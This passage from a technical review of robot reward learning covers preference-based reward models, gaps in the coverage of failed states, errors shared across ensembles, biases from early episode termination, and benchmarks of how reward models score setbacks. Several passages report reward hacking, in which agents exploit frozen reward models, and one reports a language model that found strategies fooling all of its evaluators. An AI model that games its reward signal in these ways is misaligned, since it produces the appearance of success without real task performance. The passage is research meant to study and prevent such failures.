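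When the samplers trained for longer, they earned more true reward, but the relearners earned less. Samplers trained for 8 million steps produced mostly clips of good running, while those trained for 1 million produced a broader range of good and bad movement. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model fitted mostly to good running gives poor guidance to a new agent, which starts out moving badly. A skilled robot that has just fallen faces much the same problem, because it also has to pass through low-reward states that clips of skilled behaviour rarely contain.

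This explanation is a hypothesis, since the experiment varied the amount of training and didn't directly vary the mix of clips. The effect also doesn't occur in every environment. In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner, longer sampler training moved the learned reward further from the true one but didn't noticeably harm the relearners.

The effect of missing comparisons is clearer in a second grid of 20 by 20 cells, where a wall with a narrow gap separates an "inside" half from an "outside" half. The agent earns reward for staying inside, and the samplers mostly did so, which left few clips of the outside. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. The networks had given falsely high scores to some cells in the poorly covered half, which the paper calls "reward delusions",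 and a new agent could seek out those cells.

Averaging five networks solved the problem in this grid. Every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. An unusually high score in one network usually doesn't appear in the other four, so averaging lowers it. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so someone watching only the samplers would have missed the difference.

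### What coverage theory requires

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove when a fixed set of comparisons is enough to learn a good policy. In their setting people compare whole trajectories, from the start of an episode to its end. The main theorem assumes the following:

- The chance that a person prefers one trajectory depends only on the difference in true reward, and rises with it along a known curve, such as the Bradley-Terry curve.
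- The true reward function is among those that the reward model can represent.
- The total reward of any trajectory lies between zero and a known maximum.
- The pairs are independent draws from fixed sources.
- The learner knows how the world responds to each action. (An extension drops this, but then the data must also cover those responses.)
- The comparisons cover the target policy, meaning the policy that the learner wants to match.

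The coverage coefficient, C, makes the last assumption precise. Each candidate reward function has an error in estimating the target policy's advantage over some reference behaviour, and a typical error on the pairs that people compared. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over all candidates. If no compared trajectory shows a face-down robot, a candidate that is wrong only about that position makes no error on the data, so C can be infinite for a target policy that passes through it.

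The number of comparisons needed grows with C²·κ²/ε², where ε is now the acceptable shortfall in reward and κ is one divided by the slope of the preference curve at its flattest point. For the Bradley-Terry curve, κ is about 22 if total rewards can differ by up to 3, and about 150 if they can differ by up to 5. This is because, as in the three-state example, people's answers contain little information about the size of the gap in reward when they nearly always prefer the same clip.

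The guarantee also requires the learner to consider every reward function that fits the answers almost as well as the best one, and to choose the policy whose worst case across those functions is best. Ordinary training uses only one fitted reward function, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

Zhan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee efficient learning from data that are only known to cover each step separately, even if the true reward is a simple sum over steps. This is because each answer is about a whole trajectory, which can be much rarer in the data than its individual steps. For example, if each of ten steps is twice as common under the target policy as in the data, the whole trajectory can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common.

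Less coverage is needed if people compare two *actions in the same state*. The data then mainly have to cover the states that the best policy visits and the actions available in them. The theorem for this case assumes that people judge an action by how well things would go if the best policy took over afterwards, and that the best action is seldom only slightly better than the next best. The 2017 system almost never produced pairs from the same state.

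*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger condition called uniform coverage. It studies several agents learning from partly corrupted data, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Uniform coverage means that the *differences* between compared trajectories vary in every direction of the feature space, so that the data constrain every weight. Single steps must also vary in every direction, so that the learner can learn how the environment behaves. When an agent observes its rewards directly, coverage of the single steps is enough. Weaker coverage can make the error much larger. With 1% of the data corrupted, the error scales with √0.01 = 0.1 instead of roughly 0.01, before other factors.

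Even with good coverage in this sense, a small dataset may not order the failed states. In the three-state example, the differences "upright minus kneeling" and "upright minus face-down" together determine "kneeling minus face-down", so comparing these pairs is enough in principle. But 27 identical answers are too few to measure the differences.

The theorems also measure success from the normal starting states. If the best policy never falls, the comparisons can cover it completely without including any fallen robots. The learned policy can then be close to optimal by the theorem's measure and still be unable to get up after a shove. A guarantee about recovery would have to include fallen positions among the starting states, and the comparisons would then have to cover getting back up.

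Methods that save human effort can widen this gap. Yang and colleagues criticise choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement because it can use questions on states that are irrelevant to the best policy. They instead choose pairs by differences in estimated future reward and get strong results on some manipulation tasks with as few as ten questions. But if the best policy never falls, falls count as irrelevant too.

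### Continued feedback

Much of this evidence concerns reward models that had stopped learning, so the problem could be addressed by continuing to ask people for comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. With continued feedback, people can mark down a loophole once it features "significantly in the agent's policy".

This works well for a state that the reward model scores too high, because the agent visits the state more often and so produces the comparisons that correct the score. If the robot starts spending 20% of its clips in such a state, 100 random new pairs will include about 32 that compare it with something else.

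Further comparisons may also correct a wrong ranking. A robot that settles face-down appears face-down in more clips and loses more comparisons. In the regularised example, the score for lying face-down drops below the score for kneeling after more than 20 such losses, even though nobody has compared the two positions directly.

When all failed states score equally low, the agent avoids them, so they stay rare in the clips. If a skilled robot is on the floor in 0.5% of clips, the chance that 100 random new pairs include at least one where both clips show a fallen robot is about 0.25%. The reward model can therefore go through all of training without providing a useful signal for getting up.

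The annotator's answers also have to be good. In the Atari experiments, the human annotator tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in certain directions, presumably to encourage exploration. Continued feedback of this kind created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

An agent that gathers its own experience still needs coverage. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that some coverage conditions that are enough for learning from fixed data, such as covering one good policy, are not enough for efficient exploration. That result concerns agents that observe their true reward. An agent that depends on human comparisons also needs someone to judge the states it reaches.

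### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Agreement among several reward models doesn't show that they are right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out for language models that judge answers, and the algebra applies to any ensemble. Split each model's error into a part c that all J models share and a part e that is particular to each model and independent of the others. Then

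variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(e)/J

expected disagreement = Var(e)·(J − 1)/J.

The shared error doesn't affect how much the models disagree. With three models, Var(c) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.03, the average has an error variance of 1.01, but the disagreement is only 0.02. Using a hundred models would only reduce the error variance to 1.0003. With no shared error and Var(e) = 1, three models disagree far more (0.67), yet their average has a much lower error variance (0.33).

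An error shared by every reward model in an ensemble can't be detected from their scores alone. If every model scores a state 2 points too high, the scores are the same as they would be if the state were 2 points better and the models were right. Telling the two cases apart requires a judgment from outside the ensemble or a further assumption.

The second grid of McKinney and colleagues was close to ideal for an ensemble. Each network received only the identity of the cell, so it had no features from which to infer the reward of a cell it had never seen. Its score there depended largely on its random starting weights, which differ between networks, so the errors mostly cancelled out. Robot reward models, by contrast, take in heights, angles and speeds. If three networks all learn from the same comparisons that fast movement is good, all three will rank the thrashing face-down robot above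 the kneeling one, and their errors will not cancel out.

Language-model research has found shared errors of this kind. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports that ensembles of reward models reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it, because all the members make similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined verdict of several evaluators at first improved at school mathematics problems. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, apparently because it had found strategies that worked on all the evaluators. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble approaches the best achievable result as it grows, but only if its members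 are unbiased. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the ensemble's size.

A person who compares a kneeling robot with a face-down one provides an outside judgment that the ensemble of reward models lacks. But a system that selects pairs on which the models' predictions differ is unlikely to show anyone this pair while those predictions agree.

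## Ending an episode as an unstated reward

In the examples so far, a robot that fell usually stayed in the simulation, and the reward model had to score it on the floor. Early termination leaves the reward model almost nothing to score after a fall, but the learning algorithm still counts the missing steps as zero when it calculates the agent's return. The people who compared clips didn't choose that value, and it can either strongly discourage falling or encourage it.

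Researchers commonly treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of 0 at every step. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the zero as standard practice and points out that it undervalues the time after the end if all rewards are positive and overvalues it if all rewards are negative.

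(Episodes also end when a time limit runs out. Training code can handle that case separately, by adding an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. The trouble comes from endings that the agent can bring about.)

### A constant that comparisons cannot detect

Adding a constant c to every score raises the total of a clip with L steps by cL. If both clips in a pair have L steps, then

[R(A) + cL] − [R(B) + cL] = R(A) − R(B),

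so the predicted answer and the loss stay exactly the same. The return of an episode that lasts n steps, however, changes by

c + γc + … + γⁿ⁻¹c = c·(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes last equally long, because every policy's total changes by the same amount. If the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, the constant can change which policy is best. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a grid in which each step towards a goal has a reward of -1. If that reward is changed to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, even though every comparison of equal-length clips gives the same result as before.

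Suppose a robot scores 0.2 for each upright step and −0.8 for each fallen step, and γ is 0.99, so a score repeated forever has a discounted total of 100 times that score. The robot can either stay upright forever or fall immediately.

| Scores per step | Stay up | Fall, and the episode ends | Fall, and lie there for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 upright, −0.8 fallen | 20 | −0.8 | −80 |
| −0.3 upright, −1.3 fallen | −30 | −1.3 | −130 |

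The second row is the first with 0.5 subtracted from both scores. If a fall ends the episode, the robot in the second row gets its highest total score by falling immediately, because one step at −1.3 is better than −0.3 at every step forever. If the episode continues after a fall, the total score for staying up is 100 higher than for falling in both rows.

A much smaller shift is enough to cause the reversal. With a gap of 1 between the two scores, falling becomes the better choice once the upright score drops below about −0.01. The better choice therefore depends almost entirely on the sign of the upright score, which the comparisons don't determine.

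Researchers call the two resulting errors *survival bias*, in which the agent prolongs the episode to collect more positive rewards, and *termination bias*, in which it ends the episode to escape negative ones. Survival bias happens to help when a robot should stay on its feet, but it does harm when the robot should finish a job.

A technical detail usually sets the constant. Christiano and colleagues shift the scores to a mean of zero, PEBBLE maps them to a bounded range, and other methods penalise large values. Knox and colleagues note that the papers behind these choices don't discuss what the choices imply about the behaviour the agent should prefer.

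A mean of zero isn't neutral either. If the system averages over the agent's own recent behaviour, carrying on as usual is worth about 0, which is also the value of ending the episode. Suppose a robot with such scores stumbles. Regaining its balance takes 20 steps at −0.3 each, which is worth about −5.5, while falling costs a single step at −1. If falls end the episode, the robot does better by not trying to recover its balance. (The robots of Christiano and colleagues didn't face this choice, because their episodes had a fixed length.)

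### When nothing fixes the constant

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for methods that learn from people, includes two tests for this problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the episode ends at 10 steps, or move to a third state that ends it early. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the agent should keep going. In EarlyTerm−, every reward is −1, so it should end the episode as soon as it can.

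An implementation of the 2017 comparison method performed like an expert in some runs and no better than chance in others. A program answered the comparisons correctly from the true reward, but every comparison was a tie because all clips of equal length had the same total reward. The reward model therefore kept the scores set by its random starting weights, and the task was small enough that those scores sometimes produced the right behaviour by luck.

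The same tests exposed a bias in GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which learns from an expert's demonstrations. Two implementations matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random actions in EarlyTerm−. A third did the reverse. All three implemented the same published algorithm but differed in the sign of the reward they tended to give.

The problem also appears with human judgments, not only in extreme tasks where every reward is identical. Knox and colleagues had people compare three-move clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either event ended the episode. Most other moves lost a point or two. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

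The researchers then left out the pairs with a clip that ended before its third move. On a scale where 0 is a van that moves at random and 1 is the best possible policy, the policy trained with the usual method scored −12.7. A van loses only 50 points in a collision, so this one almost certainly avoided every ending and kept losing points for its moves. With the early-ending clips included, the same method came close to the best policy. The researchers had collected those clips in a second round of 375 answers, so a fairly small number of comparisons produced the improvement.

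The method pads clips that end early with scores from the absorbing state, which the researchers fixed at 0. A clip that ends after one move therefore has one ordinary score and two zeros. Adding c to every ordinary score raises this clip's total by c and a full clip's total by 3c. The constant no longer cancels, so people's answers provide evidence about it.

Knox and colleagues call this fix imperfect. It adds the assumption, absent from the comparisons, that people value the time after the episode ends at zero. This is doubtful for a fall. Someone who watches a clip that stops when the robot hits the ground may judge it as if the robot would lie there for good, or as if it would get a fresh start.

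They also tried a different assumption about what people judge. The usual method assumes that people add up the rewards within a clip. Their alternative uses *regret*, which in a world without randomness is

regret = V(start) − [R(clip) + V(end)],

where V is the best return still available from a state. A clip has zero regret if every move in it was the best one available. Adding a constant to the rewards changes V by different amounts in different states, so it changes the predicted answers too, and the comparisons can rule out a wrong constant. On the human data without early-ending clips, this method scored 0.999.

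Regret also predicted people's answers somewhat better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. When the researchers fitted separate weights, the value of a clip's final state counted almost as much as the rewards within the clip. This is encouraging for recovery, because if people judge robots this way, they will prefer a clip in which a robot pushes itself off the floor and ends in a better position. But the researchers had taught their subjects the map and the reward for everything on it. A person looking at a humanoid on the floor knows much less about what it can still achieve.

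In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) found that clips with absorbing states reduce the bias but don't remove it. Whether the agent ends the episode depends on the total score of the best loop, where a loop is any sequence of moves that returns to its starting state. A walking robot's stride is nearly a loop. With no discounting, an agent that finds a loop with a positive total can repeat it forever and never ends the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has to end the episode to limit its losses.

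They tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids, with simulated answers based on regret. Each run used the same learned scores both as rewards to add up over time and as a direct ranking of the actions in each state, which a constant can't affect. The bias made the two uses perform differently in only 75 runs, or about 7%. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop, which nobody had set on purpose, correctly predicted which use would do better.

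### Termination as hidden supervision

If the constant happens to be positive, early termination can teach an agent a good deal without any feedback. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, demonstrated this with GAIL on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. GAIL trains a network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The discriminator's output D is its estimate that a step came from the expert, and the agent receives the reward

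r = −ln(1 − D),

which is never negative. The researchers replaced the discriminator with one that had learned nothing and gave 0.5 for every step. The agent therefore received about 0.69 at every step, whatever it did. It still reached around 1,000 points per episode, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

A constant reward contains no information about hopping. The agent learned from the rule that ended the episode when it fell, because falling cut off its reward. Whoever wrote that rule already knew that a Hopper shouldn't fall, and the rule encoded that knowledge.

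Christiano and colleagues removed early termination for this reason. They wanted to know how much an agent could learn from human comparisons alone, but had noticed that ending conditions "encode information about the task" even when the agent can't observe the reward. In the robot tasks, they replaced early termination with a penalty in the true reward for leaving the allowed range of positions. The agent didn't receive this penalty directly, so it had to learn from comparisons that falling was bad. When humans made the comparisons, they had to see falls and judge them worse.

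On the Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent. The game still restarted, so the agent experienced one continuous episode in which dying led straight to a new game. When a program answered the comparisons, it applied a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong. These experiments are weak evidence about recovery, since the restart automatically took the agent out of its worst failures.

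Fixed episode lengths have since become common in this field. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), for example, changes Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, so that each episode lasts 250 steps. The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning rewards and policies from people, recommends testing such methods only on tasks of fixed length. It adds that correcting the reward bias doesn't stop the leak of information, and only lets all methods exploit it equally. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers also fix episode lengths because learning from comparisons works so badly when they vary.

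The leak matters for an experiment that measures what an agent can learn from comparisons, but someone who just wants a robot that walks may welcome the extra information. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) uses this information openly. It lets a human observer end the episode and treats each ending as feedback, so the designer at least knows that an ending reflects a judgment.

### Giving the ending its own score

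Instead of assuming that the time after an ending is worth zero, Kostrikov and colleagues learn a score for it. They add one more input to the discriminator, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else, and set all the other inputs to 0 in that state. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert's episodes tend to end the way the agent's do. If a is the learned score of the absorbing state, the return from the last real step becomes

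r + γa + γ²a + … = r + γa/(1 − γ).

In the robot example, falling is now worth −0.8 + 99a. If a is −0.8, this comes to −80, the same as lying on the floor for good. Subtracting 0.5 from every score, including a, gives −130, and staying up remains the better choice by 100. The constant has become harmless again because every episode now lasts forever. (Calculating the sum directly with the formula proved much less stable in their experiments than learning it step by step. *LS-IQ* (2023), a later imitation method, does use the direct formula.)

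The correction matters most in tasks that end with success. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) work out when an agent with positive rewards earns more by not finishing. Suppose it earns R for each step that matches the expert and 0 for any other. Stopping just short of the goal and alternating between a useless step and a good one earns more than finishing if γ > 1 − γ², which holds for any γ above about 0.62. Kostrikov and colleagues saw such a failure with a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block. The arm failed completely with positive rewards and no score for the ending, despite 600 human demonstrations, but quickly learned the task when the ending had a learned score.

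A single score for all endings is too crude, however, if some endings are good and others bad. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In another, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In a third, touching lava ends the episode just as reaching the goal does. These are the shares of test runs in which the agent succeeded:

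| Reward | Goal only | Four doors | Goal or lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, learned | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative, constant | 100% | 38% | 65% |
| Always negative, learned | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| Learned score for the ending | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| Positive or negative, learned | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The constant negative reward is the opposite of the Hopper case. It contains no information about the task, but it was enough for perfect results in the simplest grid, where reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. In another grid with the same ending rule, the agent first had to pick up a key and unlock a door, and it succeeded in only 25% of test runs with the constant reward. When there are four doors, the agent goes to the nearest one.

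The learned score for the ending did badly with four doors because every door leads to the same absorbing state. At γ = 0.99 that state's score counts 99 times, so it can easily outweigh the difference between opening the right door and a wrong one. The percentages are rough because each comes from 60 test runs across three trained agents. Jena and colleagues also used their own variant of the method. Their preferred reward, in the last row, can be positive or negative and needs no score for the ending. Kostrikov and colleagues had reported trouble with a reward of the same form on tasks that reward survival. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's steps, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode.

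Simpler remedies set by hand whether ending an episode counts as a reward or a penalty. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes one for robot manipulation, where agents with positive rewards "stay alive" instead of completing the task. It subtracts the largest possible reward from every reward, making them all negative, so the agent does better by finishing. This suits a task that ends only with success. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the robot could escape the negative rewards by dropping it. The 2023 paper on undervalued endings instead deliberately sets a low value for the time after any ending, which suits falls but would discourage an agent from finishing a job. Both remedies work only if someone has already decided whether endings are good or bad.

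### What early termination saves and what it costs

With early termination, the reward model doesn't have to rank a kneeling robot against one lying face down, which is the hardest part of its task and one for which the comparisons rarely provide enough information. It only has to score walking far enough above the value of termination that the robot tries to stay up. Ending episodes early also saves simulation time.

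The drawback of ending episodes at each fall is that the policy gets no practice at getting up. The rule treats every fall as unrecoverable, even when the robot could recover. This does no harm if the robot can't get up and the ending is scored low enough, and some methods set a fixed penalty for such states. But the G1 humanoid of He and colleagues could roll over from its front in nearly every trial, and it would never have learned to if its episodes had ended at each fall.

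Outside the simulator, no rule ends the episode when the robot falls. The robot stays on the floor, and its policy has to choose actions in positions that did not occur in training. Training could include these positions by starting some episodes on the floor or by continuing the simulation after a fall. Either change would again require the reward model to score fallen positions, for which it has few comparisons.

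## How current robot reward models score failures and setbacks

A reward model could need fewer comparisons of failed states if it could already recognize failure. The small networks of 2017 started from random weights, with no earlier training. Most robot reward models of 2025 and 2026 start from a *vision-language model*, a large neural network trained on huge collections of images and text that can answer questions about a picture. Those collections very likely included pictures of spilled drinks and toppled shelves, so the model has seen such failures before it is trained on any robot videos.

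Nearly all of this work is about robot arms that handle objects, so the typical state after a failure is a cup on the floor or a book in the wrong place rather than a humanoid on its back.

### What has changed since 2017

Each reward model of Christiano and colleagues served one task, and it learned from comparisons while the policy was training. A current model receives video frames and a written instruction, such as "put the books back", so a single model can score many tasks. Its makers usually train it once, on recordings from many robots, and freeze it before a policy trains on its scores. (Ibarz and colleagues had found that agents exploit frozen reward models persistently.)

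*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 such methods. Some estimate whether the task is done, others how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how much time remains. Some still fit the Bradley-Terry model to comparisons, but many learn from elapsed time, a label that takes almost no effort to produce. If a successful demonstration lasts 20 seconds, the frame at 5 seconds gets a progress label of 0.25 and the last frame gets 1.

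Labels based on elapsed time don't work for a failed attempt, because progress can stall or reverse. Somebody would have to watch the video and judge how much of the task was done at each moment. There are also few failed attempts to label, because people recorded most of the large datasets to teach robots by imitation. Open X-Embodiment, for example, contains about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) drew on this dataset and gave every original episode the top grade.

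So failed states are scarce here too, but mainly because most of them never entered the recordings.

### Failures made out of successes

RoboReward grades a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues made low-graded examples from successful videos by changing the instruction paired with the video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot on the stove". They also kept the original instruction and cut the video off early. A vision-language model then checked the results and discarded doubtful ones. The researchers added RoboArena, a collection of real policy runs scored by people, which includes real failures. The full training set has 45,072 graded episodes.

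They measured the average error in grades on 2,831 test episodes, all checked by people:

| Training data for the 4-billion-parameter model | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the cut-off videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on artificial failures nearly halves the model's error overall but makes no real difference on RoboArena. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures come from a single robot platform and don't prepare a model for the others. That may be right, but every failure in the test set outside RoboArena is also artificial, made by relabelling or shortening a success. The large improvement therefore shows that the model learned to grade artificial failures like the ones it trained on. There is no sign of a benefit on the real failures in the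 test set, all of which are in RoboArena.

The artificial failures show the robot competently doing a different task, or competently doing the right one until the video stops. Nothing goes wrong in any of them. For example, the robot never drops the pepper or has to pick it up again.

The grades are still useful for training. The 8-billion-parameter version graded each attempt by a real robot arm after the attempt ended. Reinforcement learning on those grades raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person judged each attempt. Success at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with a human judge. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

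### Comparisons that include failed attempts

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, found a way to use failed recordings that nobody has scored. Their model, Robometer, learns progress from time labels on successful demonstrations, and it also learns to pick the better of two videos. No person compares the videos. A program makes the pairs from a collection of over a million recordings:

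- A successful attempt beats a failed attempt at the same task. If both have progress scores, the higher score wins.
- An attempt at the task in the instruction beats an attempt at some other task.
- A video that runs forward beats the same video with a stretch played backwards.

The reversed videos imitate the undoing of progress, though imperfectly, since a dropped cup falls forward in time and doesn't retrace the arm's path.

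These rules apparently never pair two failed attempts that both lack progress scores. This is the same gap as with the fallen robots, even though there are a thousand times as many recordings here.

The researchers tested Robometer on 976 recordings from three institutions, none of which had been used in its training. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well it ranks finished attempts. This is the share of pairs a model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

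| Training | Kendall's τ | Score gap, success minus failure | Correlation with elapsed time in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Comparisons added, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Comparisons with failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

Comparisons help even without real failures, and adding real failures helps more. The last column shows a popular measure of quality, which hardly changes, so anyone relying on it alone would have missed the improvement.

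With Robometer as the reward, a robot arm that began with a 20% success rate on a task reached 85% after at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning, compared with 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the arm picked up the wrong object.

In a separate test of failure detection, 70 of 100 attempts had failed. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too soon. Robometer's average F1 score was 0.81 and RoboReward's was 0.74. F1 combines *precision*, the share of a model's detections that are correct, with *recall*, the share of real cases it detects, and is 1 if both are perfect. The score ranged from 0.94 for moving a banana to 0.58 for folding a towel.

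Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that many failures are rare, subtle or specific to one task, and that Robometer may misjudge failures that don't fit the common patterns in its training data. Robometer also receives no tactile data, so it can't detect a weakening grip until the object visibly slips.

### Ranking finished attempts and scoring each moment

A reward model can rank finished attempts well and still score inaccurately at the moment something goes wrong. RRM-Bench-1K, which Liang, Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, tests the two abilities separately. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots were controlled by learned policies, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid part of the task, and a program turned the marks into a score for the state of the task. In one video, a robot had put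 back some of a set of books when it swept the shelf off the table, and the score dropped to zero.

The paper calls every such drop in the task's state a "fall". "Setback" is less confusing, because "fall" could suggest that the robot fell over.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and one model that chooses between fixed answers. They checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the right direction whenever the state of the task changed from one second to the next. Setbacks made up 1,702 of the 17,381 changes, or 9.8%.

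For a separate test of ranking, they took the tenth of all attempts with the highest final scores and counted how many the robot had fully completed. These are the results for six evaluators that each used one camera:

| Evaluator | Fully completed, in its top tenth | Setbacks detected (recall) | Predicted setbacks that were real (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 93% | 4% | 21% |
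| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video at once | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| ProcVLM | 45% | 47% | 13% |
| VLAC-8B | 40% | 29% | 12% |

In a random selection, 47% of attempts would be completed, and random guesses at setbacks would be right 9.8% of the time. RoboReward picks out good attempts very well but is almost useless at detecting setbacks. The comparison is a little unfair to RoboReward, because it was designed to grade finished episodes and its five grades are too coarse for most one-second changes. ProcVLM detects far more setbacks, but only because it predicts so many, and it ranks attempts no better than chance.

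The usual measure of a reward model's quality is whether its scores rise over time in successful videos, so a model that tracked only elapsed time would do perfectly. RoboReward had one of the highest correlations with time among the specialised models, at 0.81. In most of the 131 attempts that included a setback or ended incomplete, 17 of the 27 evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

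This is tolerable for someone who only wants to pick good recordings for imitation, but not for a policy that trains on the scores at each step, especially one that has to learn recovery. Suppose the reward at each step is the change in the score. If knocking over the shelf lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, the robot gets a reward of -0.5 and can earn 0.5 by repairing the damage. If the score stays at 0.5, the robot gets no penalty for knocking over the shelf and no reward for putting the books back.

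False setbacks cause the opposite problem. The median specialised model predicted a setback in 25% of the seconds in which the task advanced. Random errors of this kind mostly average out over many attempts, but systematic ones don't, and recovery is likely to produce systematic errors. For example, an arm that missed its grasp has to back away before it can try again, and a model that scores visual closeness to the goal can mistake this for lost progress.

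Withdrawing all credit after a setback can also hide progress. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that if rewards are changes in a score, an arm that drops an object at the last step earns almost the same total as one that never touched it. They therefore add milestones whose credit remains after a late failure, which helps the agent learn that a near miss is better than doing nothing. But because the agent keeps that credit, the milestone gives it no reason to pick the object up again, so the rest of the reward has to provide one.

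### Lost achievements, empty motions and hidden outcomes

Recall in the table is low partly because of how a program converted the annotators' marks into scores. About half of the setbacks are the ends of failed attempts, and another 41% follow a drop or a failed release. During an attempt, the program added provisional credit, then removed it when the attempt failed. A reward model that never gave this credit has none to remove, so it counts as wrong.

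Only 66 setbacks, from seven attempts, undid progress the robot had really made. Robometer detected 55% of these, although it predicts setbacks in only about 15% of all cases. The larger of two recent Robo-Dopamine models, which compare a "before" image with an "after" image, detected 68% but predicts setbacks about a third of the time. RoboReward detected none. VLAC-Cut, the best specialised single-camera model on setbacks overall, detected 15%. When the bookshelf fell over, the scores from five of nine evaluators dropped to nearly zero, while those from VLAC-Cut and one other ended higher than before. The detection percentages come from only seven attempts, so one unusual video could change the ranking.

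A different test is whether evaluators give credit for motion that has no effect, such as wiping a table with nothing in the gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In one video, a robot arm moves as if watering a plant but doesn't water it, and six of nine evaluators kept or raised their scores afterwards.

The benchmark has 34 failed attempts in which the robot either moved without effect or broke a condition of the task, for example by using the wrong basket. Liang, Lin and colleagues measured how often each reward model gave these attempts a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. Under the last two, a policy could earn a success-level score without completing the task.

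The camera view also affects how well evaluators perform. For 347 videos in which the view hid some of the evidence, the researchers had a better view of the same attempt, and 24 of 26 evaluators did worse with the obstructed view. In one successful attempt, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 with the front camera and 0.04 with the wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer.

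None of the evaluators could indicate that the evidence was insufficient to judge. On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models answered "closer to the goal" in 55% to 99% of cases, partly because the instructions allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers. When the same models scored a whole video at once and could repeat a score, they mostly left the score unchanged.

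Adding cameras partly solves the problem. On a subset of attempts with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on setbacks rose from 0.35 with one view to 0.51 with all three. The extra views help with dropped objects, which often land outside a single camera's view.

### A dataset made mostly of failures

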